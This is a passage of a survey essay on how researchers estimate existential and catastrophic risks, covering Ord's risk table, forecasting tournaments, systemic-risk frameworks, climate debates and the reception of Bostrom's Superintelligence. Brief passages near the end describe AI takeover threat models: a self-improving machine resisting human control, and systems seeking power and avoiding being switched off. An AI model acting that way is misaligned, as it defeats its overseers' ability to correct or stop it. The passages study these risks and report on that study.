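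The strict bound of 1 in 14,000 a year allows a risk of about 0.7 per cent a century, far above the 1 in 10,000 per century that Ord gives for natural causes. The bound comes close to Ord's figure only if one counts the two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived and uses the weaker one-in-ten standard. It is then 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

There is also an objection to using the survival record at all. Only a species that lasts long enough to develop science can date its own fossils. If that always takes about 200,000 years, every species that can check its record will find that it has survived about that long, however dangerous the world is.

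Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that this argument works only if science could hardly have arisen earlier. Suppose science depends on a chance step that takes a million years on average, while extinction takes a thousand. Nearly all species in that position die out first. The few that develop science must have taken the step quickly, typically within about a thousand years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. Humans' long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. In this model, the selection effect raises the strict bound by only about a fifth, however slow the step is.

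Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also modelled a step that becomes more likely over time, a series of steps, and a fixed waiting time. The survival record loses its value as evidence if the wait is fixed or very nearly fixed. The series model, for example, needs 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record unsurprising at the strict bound, and the chance of science arriving within the first 10,000 years is then less than one in a trillion. The researchers think it unrealistic to be that confident that science could not have arrived early. They point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Making stone tools is much simpler than dating fossils, but the early tools suggest that the timetable could have varied.

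Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on humans having been lucky. The highest of the usual estimates for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1 in 5,600 per century for a typical species. Hominin species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Both figures imply extinction rates well within the bound.

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it does not cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Human activity now affects the risk from some natural hazards, because air travel spreads diseases and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Baum's caution that the estimate leaves out how old threats interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede this, but calculate that modern conditions would have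 to have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous for it to pose an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year.

Estimates for the dangers people have created are only rough illustrations. President Kennedy guessed that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. Combining that guess with another, that one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, gives a risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for that year, over four times the strict bound.

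### Extrapolating and multiplying

Astronomers have some of the best data on any hazard. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord said that an asteroid over 10 kilometres across has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in an average century. The chance for the next century is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers think they have found all four such asteroids near the Earth's orbit, and none is on course to hit. Comets of that size are about as likely to hit and much harder to spot.

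Even with data this good, estimates of the existential risk differ widely. Astronomers can determine how often large objects hit Earth, but not how many people would survive the aftermath. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets this century at 1 in a million. Jean-Marc Salotti, who thinks some people would survive an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, calculated in 2022 that the chance of an extinction-level impact was about 1 in 300 million.

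If a disaster has no precedent, researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Some assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. They fit the curve to past attacks and use it to estimate the probability of one that kills billions. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the same pattern holds for attacks far deadlier than any in the data.

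Another method is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of a pandemic from research that makes influenza more dangerous by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker is infected by the chance that the infection gets out. According to Beard and colleagues, Ron Fouchier, a virologist who worked on such viruses, used the same model for the same risk, but his estimate differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million. The estimates differed partly because the researchers disagreed about how far past accidents still apply now that laboratories have become safer.

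Fault trees, which engineers use to trace how a machine might fail, extend this approach to many routes at once. The analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards, marking where several things must go wrong together and where any one is enough. Bayesian networks can also represent causes that influence each other. Beard and colleagues rated these networks among the most rigorous methods, but found that nobody had yet applied them directly to existential risk.

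### Asking people

The simplest method is for one person to give a figure. Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, and the Stern Review's 0.1 per cent a year, which Thorstad's argument uses, is also a judgement. Beard and colleagues complain that such numbers come without clear reasoning and gain authority from the fame of whoever gives them. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who publish estimates report having had any.

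Surveys average out some individual errors, provided the respondents don't share biases. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. The 13.6-point range comes from different wordings of the question.

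Combining medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1, 50 and 90 per cent respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives a risk of 25 per cent, but the experts' own overall estimates are 0.9, 25 and 9 per cent, with a median of 9 per cent.

In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. A skilled interviewer can also help. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and then what properties such a disease would need. All but one eventually gave useful answers, though none was willing to be quoted. The exception said that public health services would always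 stop such a disease in time.

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, work well for near-term events but poorly for extinction, because no one would be alive to collect winnings. Beard and colleagues scored all these methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. None did well on everything, and the easiest methods, which have produced many of the numbers people quote, generally did worst on rigour.

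### Ord's one in six

The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice*. They are Ord's own degrees of belief about existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Chance in the next 100 years | As a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks (such as dystopias and nanotechnology) | 1 in 50 | 2% |
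| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Environmental damage of other kinds | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Adding the rows gives 19 per cent, but that double-counts futures in which more than one catastrophe would have struck. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of avoiding them all is

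0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 ≈ 0.82,

where the last factor covers everything at 1 in 1,000 or below. The total risk is therefore about 18 per cent, or 1 in 5.6, which Ord's 1 in 6 matches to within rounding. If the risks tend to occur together, for instance because a world that mishandles AI would also mishandle biotechnology, the total is a little lower.

Without AI, the total would fall to about 9 per cent. About 5 of those points come from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, for which there is hardly any evidence. Nuclear war and climate change, the two human-made dangers that scientists have studied most, together contribute about 0.2 points.

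Ord's figure for AI combines about a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with about a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His figure for engineered pandemics is much higher than his figure for natural ones because evolution doesn't select viruses for killing everyone, while a weapons programme or a cult might.

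These estimates are forecasts that take into account whatever people do to prevent a catastrophe. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks, the total risk would be about 1 in 3. A catastrophe counts from the moment humanity can no longer avert it, even if the deaths come later. That matters for climate change, where the worst effects could arrive centuries after the emissions.

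In the book, Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The total would be about 47 per cent if all of them were three times too low, and about 6 per cent if all were three times too high. Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, thought even this margin was too narrow. His *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) also points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The term might mean only systems that seize control, or also systems that faithfully serve a tyrant. If it excludes systems that serve a tyrant, the table has no obvious place for that risk.

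Four years later, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) reviewed the four most discussed risks but gave no new figures. The old figures were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were well below the worst scenario, and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming for doubled carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, which makes extreme outcomes less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of funding for nuclear arms reduction work.

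Ord saw large changes in both directions in the risks from pandemics and AI. Vaccine developers had been far quicker than expected during COVID-19, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing and were not inherently agents, which eased the fear Ord had focused on in the book. But he expected people would be able to turn them into agents, as developers have since done, and he worried about the race between large technology companies.

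### The Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table is one person's opinion. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what a large group would conclude after debating the same questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months, 89 of them experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, though earlier research found that their advantage shrinks for events more than a year away.

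*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the design was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. Mixed teams competing for money were expected to converge on good answers, but they did not. The median expert ended with a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The groups were proportionally closer on whether some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, at 20 and 9 per cent.

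Months of discussion barely narrowed these gaps. The institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI, and reported in 2024 that neither side had moved much towards the other. The worried group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the gap between the two groups' estimates partly reflects who worries enough about these risks to study them. The tournament's extinction figures are not directly comparable with Ord's, which also cover collapses and dystopias that people survive.

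By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast.

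Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what actually happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, experts more than superforecasters. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

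These results don't show which group is right about extinction. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The AI results are some reason to discount low estimates that assumed slow AI progress. But the four AI questions concern the same trend, so they are close to a single piece of evidence, and someone could misjudge how fast AI advances but be right that people will keep it under control. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

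Newer surveys have looked more at why experts disagree. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to know the least about such arguments. This might be because the arguments are persuasive, or because people who already find them plausible are more likely to read them.

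### Numbers in dispute

Baum (2022), in *Book Review*, praises the scholarship of *The Precipice* but counts its quantitative risk analysis among its errors, objecting that the estimates do not rest on the evidence in the book. Ord largely admits this, telling Wiblin and colleagues that a couple of pages on a risk would not force anyone to accept his number for it. Baum had already warned, in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), that quick, simple estimates are tempting and that their flaws are easy to overlook. The criticism seems right about the four rows that make up nearly all of Ord's total. A reader could accept every fact in the book and still put the risk from AI at 1 in 100 without making a mistake Ord could point to.

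Cassidy and Mani's estimate of volcanic risk is much higher than Ord's because the two measure different events. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, the volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani used ice cores to estimate how often magnitude 7 eruptions occur, and put the chance of one this century at 1 in 6. Tambora's eruption in 1815 was of that size, and it caused failed harvests on several continents but came nowhere near ending civilisation. Ord's figure for supervolcanoes, 1 in 10,000, is the chance that an eruption permanently destroys humanity's potential, which would take a far larger one.

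The frequency of supereruptions, which throw out at least ten times as much material as a magnitude 7 eruption, links the two kinds of figure. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate that supereruptions happen every 17,000 years, or about a 1 in 170 chance per century. Ord's 1 in 10,000 would then mean that about one supereruption in sixty is an existential catastrophe. But they also cite an older estimate of one every 1.1 million years, which would mean that nearly every supereruption is an existential catastrophe. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause extinction, so Ord's number looks more like a cautious allowance for ignorance than an estimate from the record. Cassidy and Mani's figure is more useful to a government deciding how much food to store.

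Some assessors, such as the research organisation RAND, avoid the problem by not centring their work on probabilities. Ord thought it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a book about these risks and describe them only in words. A "serious" risk could mean a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-a-million chance, like that of dying on a drive to the shops, which is still worth a seat belt. Words alone may also not show how far two assessments differ. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low" in likelihood, whereas Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from one at 1 in 30.

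Nobody can check Ord's 1 in 6 against outcomes, since this century will happen only once, but people can still check the estimates behind it. Beard and colleagues point out that anyone who states a degree of belief has to give reasons for it, which others can then challenge or update. Giving the risk as a number, rather than just calling it "high", also lets readers recalculate it. Someone who now thinks the chance of creating AI more intelligent than humanity this century is 90 per cent, not 50, but agrees with Ord about everything else, would raise the risk from AI from 10 to 18 per cent and the total to about 1 in 4.

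## From single hazards to failures of connected systems

Ord's table lists each danger separately, with its own probability. Jehn and colleagues call *The Precipice* one of the clearest examples of this approach, which dominated the field's early work. The approach suits asteroids, whose arrival doesn't depend on human activity, better than famine. A famine could follow a war, an eruption or a crop disease, and the number of deaths would depend on food stocks and trade as well as on the original cause. Many researchers have therefore turned to studying how harm spreads once it begins, taking much of their vocabulary from disaster research.

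### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

In disaster research, a hazard is the harmful event, exposure is who or what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they are harmed. In 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed well over 100,000 people in Haiti. Six weeks later an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed about 500 people. The Haitian earthquake struck close to a crowded capital, so more people were exposed. Chile also had a strict building code, which made its people less vulnerable.

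Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, an article first published in 2018, apply these terms to human extinction and permanent collapse. They write the risk as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

Nobody can put real numbers into this formula, but it shows that reducing any one of the three factors reduces the risk, and that a modest hazard can do enormous damage if the other two are large. Liu and colleagues think the field has concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly through many interacting problems. They accept that some hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth, would be too big for resilient institutions to make any difference.

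They divide vulnerabilities into four types according to how they arise.

| Type | How it arises | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ontological | From being human | Constant need for food, water and air |
| Passive | People fail to build a defence | No refuges; little investment in food that could be produced without much sunlight |
| Active | People build or run something without enough care | The same few staple crops everywhere; centralised power grids that a solar storm could disable |
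| Intentional | Someone keeps the weakness on purpose | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack; software flaws that intelligence agencies leave open |

Looking for vulnerabilities draws attention to particular policies that a government could change while keeping its nuclear weapons. One such policy is to launch missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack, which accepts a higher chance of accidental war in exchange for stronger deterrence. A list of hazards treats nuclear war as a single entry, for which the obvious remedy is disarmament.

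People also choose to be exposed to hazards. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, although it knew the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues, who don't criticise the residents for returning, argue that societies often value culture, history or income above safety, so plans that assume otherwise will probably fail.

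The classification is less clear than the formula, because Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability and synthetic biology as a form of exposure, though most people would call both hazards. They also warn that reducing one risk can increase another. AI surveillance might detect someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a dictatorship find its opponents, or weaken deterrence by revealing the location of hidden nuclear forces.

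### From the asteroid to the food supply

Another 2018 article, *Classifying global catastrophic risks* by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, describes a catastrophe by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and the failure to prevent or mitigate it. A critical system is one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the human body to ecosystems, electricity grids and the food supply.

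Their example is a large asteroid on course for the Earth:

1. Nobody has the technology to deflect it, which is a failure of prevention.
2. The impact raises a cloud of dust, and the atmosphere carries it around the world. This is the spread mechanism.
3. The dust blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin harvests. The critical system is the food supply.
4. People can't replace the lost food, which is a failure of mitigation.

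Only the first step is specific to asteroids. A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could also block sunlight and cause famine, so a way to produce food without much sunlight would help after any of them. Avin and colleagues suggest that such food deserves more attention than it gets when researchers study each hazard alone. On the estimates in the previous section, nearly all of its value would come from feeding people after eruptions and nuclear war, since large asteroids hit the Earth so rarely. Avin and colleagues also caution that a measure that helps against several hazards isn't automatically the best one, since it still has to work at a reasonable cost.

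A crop failure in one region becomes a global catastrophe only if a spread mechanism carries the harm further. Wind, ocean currents, airports, computer networks and the exchange of ideas can all do this. Some threats also copy themselves. A virus multiplies in the body and then travels by plane, and a computer worm can move through power plants and hospitals at the speed of digital communication.

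Prevention can fail because individuals make mistakes, institutions are badly designed or international enforcement is weak. A pandemic that begins because governments underfund animal disease monitoring may spread in the same way as one that begins with a laboratory leak, but preventing them requires different policies. Avin and colleagues also cite the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, where the same authorities were responsible for supervising and promoting Japan's nuclear industry. The paper's table classifies eight scenarios by critical system and spread mechanism but leaves out prevention failures, because including them would split each scenario into many variants.

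### Moderate eruptions in the wrong places

Volcanologists measure eruptions on the volcanic explosivity index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8, with most steps representing about a tenfold increase in erupted material. *No Place to Hide*, a study of how regions might fare in a global catastrophe, links worldwide direct effects, such as ash covering whole continents, mainly to eruptions of VEI 7 and 8.

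Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argue that an eruption's location can matter as much as its size. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was about 100 times as large as the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland. The Pinatubo eruption cost about $740 million in 2021 prices, while the Icelandic eruption cost the world economy $5 billion because the wind carried its ash towards Europe and authorities closed the airspace.

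Mani and colleagues identify seven "pinch points", where important infrastructure lies within reach of volcanoes capable of eruptions between VEI 3 and 6. One is northern Taiwan, where an eruption of a volcanic group on the edge of Taipei could cut power to the company that makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced computer chips. Another is the Strait of Malacca, which carries about 40 per cent of global trade. The others are the Luzon Strait, the Chinese–Korean border region, the Mediterranean, the North Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest.

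In 2006, an earthquake set off underwater landslides in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. According to *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network*, the landslides damaged nine of the strait's eleven cables. The cables were poor backups for one another because they all ran through the same strait. Hong Kong lost 80 per cent of its communications capacity, and financial trading stopped in Korea. The repairs took seven weeks and occupied 40 per cent of the world's cable repair ships.

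It is less clear whether such disruption would amount to a global catastrophe. Mani and colleagues cite models of two VEI 6 eruptions that close the surrounding airspace. Lost output over five years would reach up to $2.51 trillion for an eruption of Mount Merapi in Indonesia and up to $7.63 trillion for one of Mount Rainier near Seattle. Both figures fall short of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold and of the projected cost of COVID-19. To meet the stricter definitions based on deaths, an eruption would have to disrupt several systems at once, or set off a war or a food crisis. Still, governments can limit such disruption by moving a cable or building a second port, while they can do very little to stop a supereruption.

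### Amplification and latent risk

Pinch points are an example of systemic risk, the risk that one failure will spread to others through the connections within a system. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues, who argue that the field initially focused on hazards and neglected vulnerability and amplification. Their 2025 framework consists of hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk.

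A system's vulnerability exists before anything goes wrong, while amplification makes the damage larger afterwards. For example, a country that imports most of its grain is vulnerable to a poor harvest abroad. If such a harvest pushes up prices, exporting countries may restrict sales to protect their own people, which amplifies the shock by pushing prices up further.

A latent risk causes no harm until conditions change. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The warming this masked would do no harm as long as the spraying continued. But if a war or an economic collapse stopped it, temperatures would rise rapidly when people were least able to cope.

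Arnscheidt and colleagues also reject the idea that hazards mostly come from outside society. Nuclear arsenals, greenhouse gas emissions and the race to build advanced AI exist because governments and companies expect to gain from them, even when everyone else bears much of the risk.

Some researchers argue that humanity has probably become more vulnerable for three reasons. First, countries are more closely connected, with air passengers doubling from 2 to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019. Second, diversity has declined, so that much of the world's food now comes from a few grain species and a few exporting countries. Third, most people depend on technology that no individual fully understands.

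Closer connections also protect people against small shocks. A thought experiment by Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compares this to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. If each loose ladder has a 1 in 100 chance of falling in a storm, one will fall on average, and the chance of losing all of them is negligible if they fall independently. If tying them together lowers the chance of a fall to 1 in 1,000, the average loss drops from one ladder to a tenth of a ladder, but the chance of losing all 100 rises to 1 in 1,000. A company that wants to keep its average losses down would tie the ladders together, but someone worried about catastrophe might not.

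Nobody has measured whether the world as a whole has become more or less fragile, so the claim rests on these trends and on an argument about incentives. A focus on systems can also lead people to blame "the system" for choices that identifiable people make. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and 78 companies and state producers account for over 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can obscure who is responsible.

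### Climate Endgame

Climate change is a good test of this approach, because its worst effects would probably come through famine, conflict and mass displacement more than from heat itself. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that researchers have neglected the possibility that it could lead to societal collapse or even human extinction. Their research agenda has four questions:

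- Could climate change cause mass extinctions?
- How could it cause death and illness among humans on a massive scale?
- How vulnerable are societies to chains of failure that it might trigger, for example through conflict, political instability or a financial crisis?
- How can researchers combine this evidence with what they know about other global dangers?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a model in which certain low clouds break up once carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, adding another 8 °C of warming. The modellers stress how uncertain this is. The social effects of warming are harder to predict. Kemp and colleagues point out that many of the places likely to face extreme heat around 2070 are already politically fragile.

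Huggel and colleagues found a similar gap in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. None of the "key risks" in those reports is severe enough to threaten human civilisation. The reports cover the possible loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which would raise sea levels by about 10 metres, but there is little research on how that would affect societies. Much would depend on how people responded, since the rise would take centuries or millennia.

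In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agree that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes but deny that researchers have been ignoring them. They argue that the IPCC and the wider public debate already overemphasise extreme scenarios such as RCP8.5, in which emissions keep rising steeply throughout the century. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) maintain that catastrophic climate risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

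Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worry that the agenda could make climate change look unsolvable and discourage people from acting. They would also like the agenda to include research with communities developing their own solutions. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, see no conflict between democratic climate action and studying extreme risks.

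Burgess and Kemp are partly arguing about different things. RCP8.5 describes how much greenhouse gas people might emit, while most of Kemp's questions concern what a given amount of warming would do to societies. Climate scientists could rely too much on an unlikely emissions scenario and still pay too little attention to how a drought might lead to a war. Ord's later view that climate risk has fallen is also based on emissions and the likely range of warming, so it doesn't settle how well societies would cope.

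### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 the Earth scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries for processes such as climate change, biodiversity loss and the flow of phosphorus into rivers and seas. They used as their reference the stable conditions of the Holocene, the period since the last ice age, in which farming and cities developed. Each boundary is set cautiously, before the point at which a process might become dangerous and hard to reverse, so crossing one raises the risk but isn't a catastrophe in itself. In 2023 Katherine Richardson and colleagues found that humanity had crossed six of the nine boundaries, and in 2025 researchers in Potsdam reported that it had crossed a seventh, the one for ocean acidification.

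McLaughlin and Beck (2025), in *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, observe that research on planetary boundaries and research on global catastrophic risk seldom engage with each other. They attribute this mainly to timing, since planetary boundaries researchers study gradual changes that may become irreversible, while global catastrophic risk researchers tend to study sudden events. The two groups also measure different things. An Earth scientist can show that people are releasing too much phosphorus without estimating how many might die as a result, whereas most definitions of global catastrophe start from the harm to people.

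COVID-19 fits both frameworks. Some researchers suspect that the gradual destruction of wild habitats makes it easier for viruses to pass from animals to humans. The pandemic itself spread around the world within months. McLaughlin and Beck argue that keeping the subjects apart hides such links, just as separate authorities for human and animal health can make it harder to contain a disease that affects both. They would treat planetary boundaries as part of global catastrophic risk. This makes sense for pandemics and food but adds little on AI or particle colliders, which they class as unrelated to the boundaries.

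Baum and Handoh had tried to join the two in 2014, using phosphorus as their example. They argued that people might cope with crossing a boundary, but not if their institutions failed at the same time. McLaughlin and Beck doubt that this approach can cover such a wide range of catastrophes. *Climate Endgame* may be a better sign that the gap is closing, since its authors include Rockström and Will Steffen, another leading researcher on planetary boundaries.

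### What could kill everyone

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins set a much stricter test. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Their 2025 review considers how plausible this is for each hazard.

| Hazard | How it might lead to extinction |
| --- | --- |
| Supervolcano | Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could do it |
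| Asteroid of about 10 km | It might, though some researchers expect survivors |
| Climate change | The direct risk appears very low, but extreme warming remains possible |
| Other environmental damage | It could make civilisation much less resilient, but a direct route looks implausible |
| Natural pandemic | The review knows of no credible route |
| Engineered pathogen | Extinction from this alone is very unlikely but possible; mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants |
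| Nuclear war | A direct route looks unlikely, but war would leave people less able to handle other threats |
| AI | A system beyond human control might pursue goals that are incompatible with human survival; many experts think this highly unlikely |
| Technology not yet invented | This may be the greatest risk, but nobody can describe the route |

The systemic approach is most useful for the hazards in this table that look least able to cause extinction. In what Anjali Gopal and colleagues call a "wildfire" pandemic, for example, a deadly disease keeps so many people from work that food, water, power and policing fail, and civilisation collapses. Each step is plausible enough, but humanity would go extinct only if the people who depend least on connected systems also died, such as isolated communities that grow or catch their own food. The failures spread through the connections between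 systems, so they would harm these communities least.

Catastrophes can combine. McLaughlin and Beck compare the influenza pandemic of 1918, which spread among populations exhausted by war, with the far less deadly one of 1889–92, when there was no world war. This is weak evidence about the effect of war, because the diseases may have differed in severity. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs also struck when huge volcanic eruptions in India had already put life under stress. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still conclude that human extinction is "a very high bar" for several of these threats together.

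This objection is fair when systemic models are used to explain extinction, but much weaker when they are used to study collapse. A collapse that killed billions of people would be among the worst events in history even if humanity recovered. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis, for example, would count those deaths regardless of what happened to later generations.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that avoiding such disasters would leave humanity better prepared for threats that could cause extinction. Survivors of a nuclear war might not have the resources to divert an asteroid. Arnscheidt and colleagues also share Bostrom's worry that survivors might lack the fossil fuels to industrialise again. Scattered populations could then become too small to sustain themselves.

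How much this adds to extinction risk depends on how often a collapse would lead to extinction. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of global collapse this century, and one collapse in a hundred eventually leads to extinction. The added risk is then 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's estimate for nuclear war and a hundredth of his estimate for AI. A collapse would also interrupt the research that might produce dangerous AI or engineered pathogens. The survivors' descendants might rebuild more carefully, or they might develop the same technologies with weaker institutions. There has never been a global collapse, so we have no precedent for judging which is more likely.

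## How Bostrom's and Ord's work was received

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice* reached far more readers than the field's papers and drew much of the criticism. AI researchers at first objected that Bostrom was worrying about machines nobody knew how to build. Later critics, some from inside the field, asked whose values decided what counted as a catastrophe and what governments might do to prevent one.

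### *Superintelligence* and the AI researchers

*Superintelligence* argues that a machine able to improve itself could quickly become far more capable than people and would have reason to resist human control whatever its goal. The book is dense and mostly organizes existing ideas, but it became a *New York Times* best-seller. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015). Bill Gates recommended the book, and the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important.

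Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Jaron Lanier of Microsoft thought the argument was really about religion, with people using an end-of-days story to cope with being human. Others were more concerned about privacy, unemployment and weapons. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, complaining that the fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". On this view, a system could be brilliant at answering questions without ever acting on its own.

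Etzioni's objection was the most substantial of these. Bostrom replied that even a machine that only answered questions might contain processes that pursue goals. The distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound, but it is not very reassuring because developers have since deliberately built systems that act on their own. Feigenbaum's objection has held up less well, given that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad ten years later.

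In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports the 80 responses. Nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni called anything over 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat.

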